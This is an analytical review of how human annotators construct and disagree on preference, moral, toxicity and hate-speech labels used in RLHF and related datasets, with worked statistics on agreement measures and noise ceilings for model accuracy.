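Many psychologists think that people often construct a preference when asked for one, instead of looking up one they already have. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this view to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's judgments of the models' responses. The paper draws on two political scientists, John Zaller and Philip Converse. Zaller argued that people have a range of considerations about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind at the time. Converse found that many people's answers to political questions, asked months apart, were close to random, and inferred that these people had no attitude to report and answered anyway.

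Most people seem to give the same verdict on a clear case every time. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, average stability on the uncontroversial kidney pairs was at least 99%. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

The two views are compatible, because a person can construct a new verdict each time and still give the same answer. Suppose a person has ten considerations about a case. Each time someone asks for her verdict, three come to mind at random, and she gives the verdict that most of those three support.

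| Considerations on the stronger side | Chance of her usual verdict | Chance that two answers conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 100% | 0% |
| 8 of 10 | 93% | 12% |
| 6 of 10 | 67% | 44% |
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 50% |

She has no stored verdict in any row, but she never contradicts herself on the clearest case. In the last two rows, chance determines which considerations she thinks of, and the balance of her considerations determines how often this can change her answer. A reversal can therefore be both occasion noise and a sign that she is torn. Her answers on any one day are poor evidence of her view, but the share of her answers on each side across days provides some information about it.

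Ghafouri and colleagues agree that if someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, a developer can often treat this as a weak preference for A, but they warn that the same figure could come from a person with no view, or from irrelevant features such as the order of the options. They suggest looking at which items get inconsistent ratings. An annotator who gives very different ratings to a routine greeting is probably just filling in answers, whereas one who varies only on contested questions may be weighing real considerations differently each time. This test is sensible if the repeated items include easy cases as well as hard ones.

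### What should a label record when someone is torn?

The usual practice is to make annotators choose and to treat inconsistency as a fault. In experiments with two datasets of human feedback, Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Some of this change may come from having fewer annotators. But if the removed annotators were torn rather than careless, the new labels would reflect what people think less accurately, even if they looked consistent.

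A better label would record the verdict, whether the annotator would rather not give one, and if so, why. "I can't decide" might mean that the difference is trivial, as with one extra drink a week. It might also mean that strong reasons conflict, or that the description leaves out something important. In the last case the developer should rewrite the vignette, because collecting more verdicts won't supply the missing fact. Some workers may choose "can't decide" to save effort, but including a few easy cases would reveal them.

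How much of this a developer needs depends on the system. A hospital with one kidney has to give it to somebody, so even a weak leaning is useful, although McElfresh and colleagues suggest that a coin flip may sometimes be fairer. A chatbot advising on a care home doesn't have to choose a side. If most people are torn, it can explain that the case is hard and why, but if people are firmly divided, it should explain that instead. A soft label made from one forced answer per person can't distinguish these situations, because ten people who are each evenly torn may split five to five, as would two groups of five with settled and opposite views.

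Language models don't reliably express this kind of indecision by default. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave similar kidney choices to models released in 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models rarely chose to flip a coin, even when the researchers offered that option. Further training on a small number of human decisions made them express indecision more often, but the cases where they did so still didn't match the ones people found hard.

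## How far do annotators agree in datasets of everyday moral judgments?

Agreement in published moral datasets ranges from little better than chance to almost complete. Much of this variation comes from what the researchers asked and which items they kept. A dataset of clear cases will show high agreement even if people are divided about harder ones, so its agreement figure doesn't measure moral agreement in general.

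### Four early datasets

Only about 16% of the examples in ETHICS are about whether someone clearly should not have acted as they did. The rest cover related judgments. In the justice examples, Hendrycks and colleagues ask whether a reason for treating someone differently is one that an ordinary, reasonable person might give. In the virtue examples, they ask whether a trait such as honesty fits a character's behaviour. In the utilitarian examples, workers rank events by how pleasant a typical American would find them, which requires no moral judgment.

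Hendrycks and colleagues dropped examples with low agreement and also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing. For the longer commonsense cases, they kept only Reddit posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement. They put about 1,000 posts with split verdicts into a separate set, to test whether models can detect controversy. When a contested post was paired with a clear one, the best of the three models they tried in 2020 was more uncertain about the contested post 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

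The workers came from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. When annotators in India answered the commonsense test questions, 93.9% of their answers matched the labels. Some of the mismatches are probably slips, but others may reflect cultural differences, even though the researchers had chosen cases that people agreed on. *JETHICS* (2025) has since applied the same categories to about 78,000 Japanese examples, again leaving out those the evaluators disagreed on.

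*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collected rules instead of verdicts. Crowdworkers read 104,000 one-sentence situations from Reddit, an advice column and a collection of short stories, and wrote 292,000 "rules of thumb" in response, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Workers then labeled the judgment in each rule on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good".

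For these labels, Forbes and colleagues told workers to transcribe the rule's judgment rather than give their own, and to record any disagreement by estimating what share of people would accept the rule. Two workers who label running the blender "bad" therefore agree about what the rule means, although one of them may see nothing wrong with doing so. The estimated share is also only a guess about other people's opinions. The dataset has 365,000 sets of labels for its 292,000 rules, so most rules have just one set.

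Later researchers have worked around some of these gaps. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) notes that many situations have few rules, mostly supporting one side. The researchers added the missing side by hand, mainly by replacing judgment words with their opposites. A one-sided set of rules is weak evidence of agreement, because it may mean only that few workers wrote about the situation. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) uses 400 rules, each already labeled by 50 people. The public dataset doesn't include the annotators' gender, age or income, so the researchers obtained these details from its creators.

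*Scruples* (2020) combines 626,714 verdicts on 32,766 true stories told by people who wanted to know whether they had broken a norm. It keeps the disagreement by giving each story a soft label, which estimates how likely a member of the community is to hold each opinion. The researchers used this spread of opinion to estimate the best score a model could reach. Stories have 19 verdicts on average, but the median is only eight. If a community were evenly divided between two verdicts, eight independent voters would still split six to two or more lopsidedly 29% of the time. Commenters can also read each other's answers first, which may make a tally even more lopsided.

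*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) merges existing datasets into the Commonsense Norm Bank for Delphi, a model that gives moral verdicts on everyday situations. If the sources asked different questions, merging their labels can create false contradictions, as in the trolley example.

### Graded ratings in MM-SCALE

*MM-SCALE* takes situations from the Norm Bank and collects new judgments of them. The researchers selected situations that can be pictured, illustrated them with image generators, and paired each of 8,444 images with several possible actions. Annotators answer the question "How morally acceptable is this action in this context?" on a scale from 1 to 5. They also mark whether they based their rating on the text, the image or both.

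For example, one image shows an overheated person and a concerned older adult in a public place in daylight. Annotators rated accepting an opened bottle of water from the older stranger as neutral because of what they saw in the image, although the action might sound dangerous in writing. Another action, pressuring someone to drink from an opened bottle, is clearly harmful from the text alone.

Three annotators from the United States or Britain rate each action. They rate the actions for an image one after another on the same page, so the procedure is closer to joint than to separate evaluation.

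The researchers report an alpha of 0.74 for the ratings. By design, the actions cover the whole range from unacceptable to acceptable, which makes a high alpha easier to reach because the disagreement expected by chance is larger when ratings are widely spread. A stricter test compares pairs of actions that share an image and have average ratings at least a point apart. When the researchers held out one annotator's ratings, those ratings put the pair in the same order as the other two annotators' ratings 71.8% of the time, counting ties as half a match, compared with 50% for guessing.

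| Dataset | What people judged | Answers per item | Treatment of split opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS, short commonsense cases | Whether the narrator clearly should not have done it | 5 | Dropped unless at least 4 agree |
| ETHICS, Reddit cases | Whether the writer was in the wrong | At least 100 | Dropped below 95% agreement; some kept separately |
| Social Chemistry 101 | What a written rule implies about an act | Mostly 1 | Workers estimate how many people would agree |
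| *Scruples*, stories | Whether the writer broke a norm | Median of 8 | Kept as a spread of verdicts |
| *MM-SCALE* | How acceptable an act is in the pictured setting | 3 | Kept and averaged |

### What happens when split items are removed

Suppose a developer collects 100 cases. People all give the same answer to 68 and are evenly divided on the other 32. Five workers label each case, and the developer keeps those on which at least four agree.

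All 68 clear cases pass. Each contested case has a 37.5% chance of passing, so about 12 of the 32 pass by luck, two unanimously and ten by four votes to one. The other 20 split three to two. The table shows how often two workers agree, along with kappa if each answer is equally common.

| Cases | Number | Pairs of workers who agree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 100 | 84% | 0.68 |
| Kept cases, original workers | 80 | 95% | 0.90 |
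| Kept cases, five new workers | 80 | 92.5% | 0.85 |
| Dropped cases, original workers | 20 | 40% | −0.20 |

Kappa rose from 0.68 to 0.90 although nobody's opinion changed. This population is evenly divided on almost a third of the cases, but a reader who saw only the 0.90 might conclude that people hardly ever disagree about right and wrong.

Part of the increase also disappears when new workers label the same 80 cases. The developer chose those cases using the original workers' answers, so some of the original agreement was luck that won't carry over to new workers. The 12 contested cases that passed still have arbitrary labels, which a new worker would match only half the time. Requiring a unanimous vote would let only about two contested cases through, but in a real project it would also discard many clear cases in which one worker made a mistake.

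*MM-SCALE* provides a real example. Its researchers kept actions with widely varying ratings in the dataset, but tested what would happen without them. Removing those whose ratings had a standard deviation above 1 raised the held-out annotators' score from 71.8% to 79.9%. Three other filters raised it to between 73.8% and 77.9%. Some of this improvement is probably circular, as in the invented example, because the filters use the same ratings that the test then scores. The best score among the language models, whose answers played no part in the filtering, rose under two of the four filters and fell under the other two. (The models' scores are imprecise, so this comparison is only suggestive.)

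ETHICS tests models on widely shared judgments, so filtering its cases by annotator agreement makes sense. But a model that scores well on the remaining cases may still handle contested ones badly.

### Labels for moral concerns

Other datasets record which moral concern a text or image expresses, such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority or purity, rather than whether an act is wrong. Two annotators who read "He broke into his own brother's house" may both condemn the break-in, but one may label the concern as harm and the other as betrayal. They may also agree that a comment attacking a whistleblower appeals to loyalty, even if one shares its view and the other finds it appalling. So the level of agreement on these labels doesn't show how far people agree about what is right.

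*The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022) contains 16,123 labeled comments from 12 Reddit forums. The researchers trained 27 undergraduates for two months and chose five to do most of the labeling, partly because these five agreed well with other annotators. Choosing raters for agreement can raise reported agreement, just as choosing items that way does. At least three of the five labeled each comment, and the researchers told them not to suppress their own views to reach agreement.

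Most of the kappas were low. Trager and colleagues attribute this to how rarely moral concerns appear in the comments, and also report an adjusted version, PABAK, which ranges from medium to high. With two possible labels, it replaces the expected chance agreement with 50%:

PABAK = 2Po − 1

This adjustment can hide serious disagreement about rare labels. By majority vote, only 323 of the comments (2%) express a concern about purity. Suppose two annotators each mark purity in 20 of 1,000 comments and agree on only four of the 36 comments that either one marks. They also agree on the 964 comments that neither marks, so PABAK is 0.94, while kappa is 0.18.

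Agreement was also low for images. In *MoralCLIP*, Condez, Tavares and Magalhães (2025) split 200 images into batches and had three annotators label each batch. For each moral concern, annotators marked whether an image showed a virtue, a vice or neither. The study excluded one annotator whose answers hardly varied.

| Moral concern | Alpha | Images with a consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.42 | 85.1% |
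| Purity | 0.40 | 93.8% |
| Loyalty | 0.29 | 88.4% |
| Authority | 0.22 | 83.7% |
| Fairness | 0.18 | 94.6% |

Fairness has the lowest alpha but the highest rate of consensus. If consensus means that at least two of the three annotators agreed, it is easy to reach by chance. Annotators who ignored the images and picked "neither" 80% of the time and each of the other two labels 10% of the time would reach consensus on 95% of the images. The consensus rates are therefore weak evidence that the labels are reliable.

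Condez and colleagues used a classifier to label most of their 15,000 training images, and they cite the consensus rates as part of the evidence that the classifier captures real moral patterns. Its labels matched the annotators' majority moderately well for care (a kappa of 0.45) but hardly better than chance for authority (0.02).

Agreement also depends on the topic. In *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (Cao, Hu and colleagues, 2024), kappas for Chinese social media posts range from 0.45 for people's livelihoods to 0.92 for animal protection. The three annotators discussed the posts they disagreed on until they reached a consensus. If the kappas include labels revised this way, they overstate how well the annotators agreed independently.

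Ren and colleagues modeled individual annotators using tweets from the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, in which most tweets have labels from three or four people. Agreement, measured by alpha, was low to moderate, and lower for authority, loyalty and purity than for care and fairness. Information about the annotator improved predictions of virtue and vice labels most for authority and purity, by 19 to 20 F1 points, compared with 10 for care and 7 for fairness.

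How readily an annotator applies a label can also vary between moral concerns. Two annotators who had seen similar tweets both tended to use the harm label readily and the care label rarely. For fairness, one tended to find no moral concern, while the other was more inclined to see fairness expressed. A single correction for how readily each person uses moral labels overall would miss this difference.

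None of these datasets appears to include a retest in which the same annotators judged the same items again after a delay. Annotators in *MM-SCALE* are asked to reconfirm some ratings, but this can't replace a retest because they do so in the same tool with their first answers already given.

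## Why do annotators agree so little on toxicity and hate speech?

Calling a comment "toxic" or "hateful" both describes and condemns it. Two annotators can therefore disagree about what the comment means, whether it is acceptable, or how bad a comment must be to deserve the word. Philosophers use "thick terms" for words like "cruel" that mix description with evaluation. Labels for toxicity and hate speech are thus partly moral, and they are among the few moral labels that researchers have collected twice from the same people.

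Annotators' factual beliefs can also affect these labels. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) breaks the toxicity of Reddit comments into smaller questions, such as what a comment implies about a group and whether an expert would believe it. The claim that "white people invented civilization" is positive about a group, and under this scheme it counts as toxic only if an expert would reject it. Two annotators with the same moral views may label it differently if only one of them believes it.

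### An early test of definitions

In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) tested whether giving annotators a definition of hate speech makes them agree more. They showed 20 German tweets about the refugee crisis to 56 people. Twenty-five people, chosen at random, saw Twitter's rule against hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition. Everyone said whether each tweet was hate speech and whether Twitter should ban it, then rated how offensive it was.

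Across the two groups and three questions, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, and the definition did not consistently raise it. The researchers themselves had reached only 0.38 on a larger set of tweets. Twitter's rule prohibited attacks based on characteristics such as race or religion, but people still had to decide what counted as an attack. Ross and colleagues give the example of a complaint that refugees will live off "our money", which is unfair but may not be hate speech.

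The definition did change people's answers about banning tweets. Those who saw it wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% for those who did not. The people who saw it also gave the same answer to the hate-speech and ban questions 96.4% of the time, probably because the definition was a rule about what to ban.

The two groups ranked the tweets in nearly the same order, even though individuals often disagreed. The share of people who called each tweet hate speech correlated at 0.895 between the groups. This is compatible with the low alphas because averages are more reliable than single answers. If a single answer has a reliability of 0.24, the averages of 25 and 31 people should correlate at about 0.90.

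### Recent agreement figures

Agreement in newer datasets is mostly higher, but it varies widely. For *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), annotators reached an alpha of 0.56 on whether a text was toxic, after three rounds of training. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators who labeled tweets as hate, offensive or neutral reached a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.50. Fleiss' kappa was 0.65 for the toxicity of 158 song segments in *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (2026).

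Six German speakers judged whether TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants for *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026). Their agreement (alpha) was 0.49 on 200 comments in a pilot and 0.43 on 950 comments in the main round. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) lists Cohen's kappas for 13 hate-speech datasets, ranging from 0.28 for English to 0.79 for Kinyarwanda.

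In three of these projects, the same annotators also answered a more descriptive question, and they agreed more on it:

| Project | More descriptive question | Question closer to a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* | Does it contain profanity? κ = 0.84 | Is it toxic? κ = 0.65 |
| *Something Just Like TRuST* | Which group is the target? α = 0.66 | Is it toxic? α = 0.56 |
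| Hakimi and colleagues, main round | Does it refer to immigrants or immigration? α = 0.59 | Does it portray them negatively? α = 0.43 |

The pattern has exceptions. Whether a tweet is a scam seems to be a factual question, but *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* reports an average kappa of only 0.25 for its annotators' answers. A single tweet may not give enough information to recognise a scam.

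### Short definitions and detailed guidelines

Longer instructions can raise agreement among annotators when a short definition does not. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups and had each group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
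|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The first two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed on. People given only a short definition therefore seem to fall back on their own views, which would also explain Ross and colleagues' result.

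Members of the third group were applying the view set out in the guidelines instead of their own, so their agreement does not show that they shared a moral view. Röttger and colleagues call this prescriptive annotation and contrast it with descriptive annotation, which records what annotators believe. A platform that enforces a written policy needs prescriptive labels, but a developer who wants to know what people find hateful would learn very little from them, even if kappa were high.

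The experiment also suggests that careless slips cause only a small part of the disagreement. Pairs of answers conflicted 26% of the time in the first group but 6% in the third, although both groups labeled the same posts. Unless the guidelines also made people more careful, slips account for at most about 6 of those 26 percentage points.

Gains in agreement from other projects are harder to interpret. For *X-MuTeST* (2026), annotators relabeled the dataset after extra guidance sessions. In English, the most consistent language, agreement rose to 85%, from between 61% and 80% before. However, the annotators had already seen the posts, so they might agree less on new ones.

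Hakimi and colleagues first asked ten annotators a single question, whether a comment was anti-immigrant, and Fleiss' kappa was only 0.175. They then split the question into the two in the table above, and agreement was much higher. But they also recruited new annotators and excluded two of the eight, one of them for rarely agreeing with the others, so the new format may not explain all of the increase.

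### Missing context

Annotators often see less than the original audience did. Those in the TikTok study read each comment without the video it appeared under. An expert who relabeled 120 of the comments noted that some short ones could not be connected to immigrants without the video. Annotators may disagree on such comments because some guess at the connection and others refuse to.

Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Natural Language Understanding*, tried to supply the missing context for 76 posts from HateXplain, a dataset in which three annotators had labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. They chose only posts on which the three annotators had disagreed. Three of the researchers then relabeled each post after reading other posts by the same writer. They changed 37 of the 76 labels (48.7%) and counted the labels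 they replaced as errors.

This is weak evidence that context corrected the labels. If opinion on a post is evenly divided between two labels, a new vote will change the result about half the time without any new information. The researchers also introduced the United Nations definition of hate speech and discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. Their alpha before the discussions was 0.52, so they still disagreed even with the context. A fairer comparison would have had a second group relabel the posts without the extra context.

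Giving annotators more context can also change what they are judging. A writer's other posts help show what he meant, so they are relevant if the label is about his hostility. They are much less relevant if it is about the effect on readers, since a stranger who comes across one post doesn't see the others. Annotators who see the same conversation can still read it differently. The *ToxiREX* annotators saw each comment in its Reddit thread, and Schouten and colleagues found that apparent disagreements often reflected defensible interpretations.

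### Rare labels and different cut-offs

Some low scores come from the rarity of hate speech, since kappa falls when nearly all the labels are the same. In four of the datasets that Belay and colleagues list, all the annotators agreed on about three quarters of the texts, but the kappas are very different:

| Dataset | Full agreement | Most common label | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, from the social network Gab | 75% | Not hate, 91% | 0.28 |
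| Twi | 75% | Abuse, 84% | 0.48 |
| Hausa | 76% | Neutral, 68% | 0.65 |
| Yorùbá | 76% | Abuse, 50% | 0.71 |

The English dataset also has two possible labels while the others have three, and four people labeled each Yorùbá text instead of about three. But a developer who compared only the kappas of the English and Hausa datasets would greatly overestimate the difference in how often annotators agreed.

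Percentage agreement has the opposite weakness. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) reports that agreement rose from 69% to 93% over four rounds of labelling posts from Myanmar, but two annotators who never mark anything as hateful will agree every time.

Annotators can also disagree because they have different cut-offs for applying a label. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators all agreed on 62% of items in one round. In the next round, a new annotator replaced one of them, and full agreement fell to 39%. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of items, while the other two found it in 30.0% and 24.7%.

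Because their rates were so far apart, the three could all have said "stigma" on at most 24.7% of items and "no stigma" on at most 33.3%. They could therefore have agreed on at most 58% of items, even if they had ranked every item in the same order. They actually agreed on well below 58%, so different cut-offs can't explain all of the disagreement.

### Contested topics and differences of view

Agreement in the TikTok study depended strongly on the topic. The table shows how often two annotators gave a comment the same label:

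| Topic | Comments | Agreement between pairs | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal violence | 16 | 56% | 0.08 |
| Border control | 13 | 61% | 0.06 |
| Refugees and asylum | 20 | 65% | 0.25 |
| Islam | 10 | 69% | 0.15 |
| Rhetoric of rejection | 12 | 92% | −0.03 |
| Support for the AfD, an anti-immigration party | 108 | 95% | 0.50 |

Most of the samples are very small. If one of the 16 comments about criminal violence had received a unanimous label instead of a split one, agreement on that topic would have risen by about 4 points, so the order of the four contested topics is not very reliable. The gap between contested and clear topics is more reliable because the four contested topics together have 59 comments, with an average agreement of 62%, and agreement was similar (65%) on 41 comments about Ukraine.

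The percentages still exaggerate the contrast. Each annotator labeled only 2% to 8% of the comments supporting the AfD as hostile to immigrants, probably because many did not mention immigrants. Two people who each marked a random 5% of these comments would agree on about 90% of them. The rhetoric of rejection is an extreme case, where agreement was 92% but alpha was just below zero.

One annotator labeled 37% of comments in the main round as hostile, compared with 16% to 29% for the others, but the gap depended on the topic. On welfare and economic competition, this annotator marked 65% of comments as hostile and the others marked 18% to 33%. On support for the AfD, the annotator marked 6%, much like everyone else. Subtracting a fixed amount to correct for a lower cut-off would therefore not remove the difference. The annotator may have a different view of when complaints about the cost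 of immigration become hostile.

Annotators' social identity is one source of disagreement. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. But people with the same identity can disagree too. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that agreement within communities is low for texts containing slurs, which some members reclaim.

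### When the same annotators label the items again

In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023), annotators labeled the same hate-speech items again after a delay, and on average 74.5% of the labels stayed the same. The figure for offensive language was 74.4% in the later four-task experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, which used the same recruitment platform and a comparable delay.

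In the later experiment, two different annotators gave a text the same offensive-language label 68.3% of the time. Annotators who labeled the same text twice agreed with themselves only about six percentage points more often. The texts were deliberately difficult, and people would probably be more consistent on ordinary posts.

Across all four tasks, the least consistent of the 16 annotators repeated 67.5% of their labels and the most consistent repeated 81.5%, so the instability did not come from a few careless workers.

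Annotators seem to have been somewhat unsure about most of the offensive-language texts, rather than only a few. The share of annotators who repeated their label varied between texts with a standard deviation of 15 points. If all the texts had been equally unstable, chance would have produced a standard deviation of about 11 points with this many annotators. If annotators had been certain about half of the texts and had answered the other half by coin toss, it would have been about 27 points. The actual figure is much closer to the first case.

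Annotators may disagree partly because the question is vague. Someone without a fixed idea of what "offensive" covers has to decide again each time, and may then disagree with herself as well as with others. This would fit the large effect of detailed guidelines in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, but that experiment used different posts and had no retest. Researchers could test the explanation by asking people to label the same posts twice and giving half of them detailed guidelines. If the explanation is right, the guidelines should make people more consistent with themselves as well as with one another.

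## What ceiling does label noise put on a model's measured accuracy?

The noise ceiling is the best score a perfect predictor could reach. It depends on how often people change their answers, whether the changes are spread evenly or concentrated in a few verdicts, and whose answers the model has to match.

### Ratings on a scale

In the simple model of reliability, a rating is a stable judgment, T, plus an error unrelated to it. Suppose a model predicts T exactly. The covariance of its predictions with the ratings (a measure of how far they vary together) is then the variance of T, because the errors add nothing on average. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

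ceiling = variance of T / (SD of T × SD of ratings) = SD of T / SD of ratings = √reliability

The retest correlation for sacrificial dilemmas averaged 0.66, so a perfect predictor of each person's stable judgment would correlate with one round of ratings at √0.66, or about 0.81. This is higher than 0.66 because a retest compares two noisy sets of ratings, while only one side of this comparison is noisy.

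If the model's own answers vary, its ceiling is lower. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) allows for this by multiplying the two reliabilities:

ceiling = √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the model)

Noise in the model's answers may lower the ceiling on its measured accuracy very little. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) compares 200 people's survey answers two weeks apart with two runs of a language model that simulated the same people. On the numeric questions, the people's two sets of answers correlated at 0.79 and the simulations' at 0.97. The ceiling on the correlation between the simulations' answers and the people's is therefore 0.88, compared with 0.89 for a perfectly consistent model.

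Dividing a model's correlation by the ceiling estimates how well the model predicts the stable judgments. A correlation of 0.70 with the dilemma ratings would become 0.70 / 0.81, or 0.86. A weak correlation can stay weak after this correction. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a model's predictions of how safe places look correlated with people's ratings at 0.26. The ceiling was 0.74, so the corrected correlation is only 0.36.

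### Yes-or-no labels

For yes-or-no labels, the ceiling is the average probability that a person gives her usual answer. Suppose 15% of answers change when people judge the same cases again. If every answer has the same chance p of departing from the person's usual one, two answers conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), so

2p(1 − p) = 0.15

p = (1 − √(1 − 2 × 0.15)) / 2 = 0.082

A perfect predictor of people's usual answers would match about 92% of their labels.

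Now suppose that 30% of verdicts are coin flips and the other 70% never change. Half of the coin flips come out differently the second time, so 15% of all verdicts again change. But the best predictor matches only the fixed verdicts and half of the coin flips, for an accuracy of 70% + 15% = 85%.

The same retest rate therefore fits a range of ceilings. If a share d of answers change,

lowest ceiling = 1 − d

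highest ceiling = (1 + √(1 − 2d)) / 2

For a given rate of retest agreement, the ceiling is lowest when some verdicts are pure chance and the rest are fixed, and highest when the instability is spread evenly across verdicts. Someone who is completely torn often departs from her usual answer on both occasions. Those two answers match, so a retest misses many of her departures.

| Labels | Answers that change | Ceiling |
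|---|---|---|
| Sacrificial dilemmas, ignoring the midpoint | 14% | 86% to 92% |
| A controversial kidney pair | 21% | 79% to 88% |
| Offensive language, on difficult texts | 26% | 74% to 85% |

For the kidney pair, participants gave up to 20 answers each, so the ceiling can be read directly from their average stability of about 86%. (This is slightly too high, because the same answers determined which choice counted as usual.)

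Narrowing the range takes more than one retest. In the example with 15%, a third answer from each person hardly helps, because 22.5% of people would give a mixed set of three answers under either assumption. With four answers, about 3% of sets would split two to two if everyone had the same small chance of slipping, compared with about 11% if 30% of verdicts were coin flips.

### One rater, a majority or the full spread

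These ceilings are for a model that predicts each person separately. Most models give one answer per case, so stable differences between raters also lower their score. Take the invented ratings used earlier, in which differences between cases made up 40% of the variance, raters' severity 10%, their stable responses to particular cases 30%, and occasion noise 20%. If different raters judge each case, the ceilings are:

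| What the model predicts | Predictable share of variance | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One rating, knowing the case and the rater | 80% | 0.89 |
| One rating, knowing only the case | 40% | 0.63 |
| The average of 5 raters, knowing only the case | 77% | 0.88 |
| The average of 20 raters, knowing only the case | 93% | 0.96 |

The last two rows use the Spearman-Brown formula, which *SCRIBE* (2026) also uses to calculate noise ceilings. If one rating has reliability r, the average of n ratings has reliability nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). In the study of how safe places look, the estimated ceiling rises from 0.37 with one rating per image to 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty.

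Matching a typical human rater is often a much lower standard than reaching the ceiling set by label noise. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) gives both figures for ratings of how fluently language learners speak. A perfect model could correlate with the average of 80 raters at 0.99, but a single trained rater reached only about 0.6. A developer whose model reached 0.6 could truthfully report "human-level" performance even though the model was far below the 0.99 ceiling.

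The choice of target matters just as much for yes-or-no labels. Suppose 70% of people would call the break-in wrong. The best single answer, "wrong", matches a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, the majority of five people 84% of the time, and the majority of 25 people 98% of the time, although 30% of people disagree with it in every case.

*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) shows the same effect in real data. Four people and an automated judge scored 168 images. The judge's agreement with each person, measured by a version of kappa, was between 0.53 and 0.58. Its agreement with the majority was 0.73, higher than the agreement between any two people.

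A model can also predict how people's answers will split, such as 70% "wrong" and 30% "not wrong". Researchers often score these predictions by cross-entropy, which averages the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each person's answer. Lower is better, but the best possible score is usually above zero. For a 70-30 split, it is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or 0.61, because even someone who knows the split can't tell which answer the next person will give.

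### Estimating the best score in *Scruples*

In a real dataset, nobody knows the true split for each case. *Scruples* introduces a method called BEST, which estimates the score of an imaginary oracle. The oracle knows what share of the community would give each verdict on a story, but not which votes people actually cast.

BEST first uses the vote counts for all the stories to estimate how divided opinion typically is. It then combines this estimate with each story's own votes to find which splits are plausible for that story, and averages the oracle's score over them. A story with two votes, both against the narrator, therefore doesn't count as unanimous. In simulations where the oracle's true accuracy was known, the estimate was off by 0.1% with vote counts like those in the dataset and by 1.1% with three votes per item.

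*Scruples* also contains 10,000 pairs of actions, and workers chose the less ethical action in each pair. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the possible verdicts, so rare verdicts count as much as common ones.

| | Oracle (estimated) | People | Best model tested in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Pairs of actions | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

On the stories, the models scored far below both people and the oracle, so label noise can't have been their main problem. On the pairs, the best model scored close to people but still somewhat below the ceiling. The researchers warn that human performance is a misleadingly low target for ambiguous cases.

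BEST treats votes as independent. If some Reddit commenters follow the verdicts they have read, opinion looks less divided than it is, and the estimated ceiling is too high for a model meant to predict what people would think on their own. BEST also can't distinguish a careless vote from a settled minority view, since both make a story look divided.

### The disagreement deconvolution

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) use repeated labels to separate disagreement between annotators from each annotator's own inconsistency. They compare a model's prediction with each annotator's "primary label", the one the annotator would give most often if she labeled the item many times without remembering her earlier answers.

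Gordon and colleagues' main example is the Jigsaw dataset, in which annotators marked 1.8 million online comments as toxic or not. The dataset includes about 100,000 repeated labels. They grouped the comments by how divided the annotators were, then used the formula above to convert the rate at which repeated labels changed in each group into p, the chance of departing from the primary label. In the group where 55% to 60% of labels were "toxic", 29.1% of repeated labels changed, so p is 17.6%.

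Random departures pull any split towards 50-50. To undo this, the method calculates

share of primary labels = (observed share − p) / (1 − 2p)

If six of ten annotators call a comment toxic, the estimated share whose primary label is "toxic" is (0.60 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352), or about 65%. The researchers then scored an oracle that always predicts the majority label. It would get a perfect score on an ordinary test set, because the majority label is the answer key.

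| Task | Measure | Against all individual labels | Against estimated primary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | ROC AUC | 0.70 | 0.73 |
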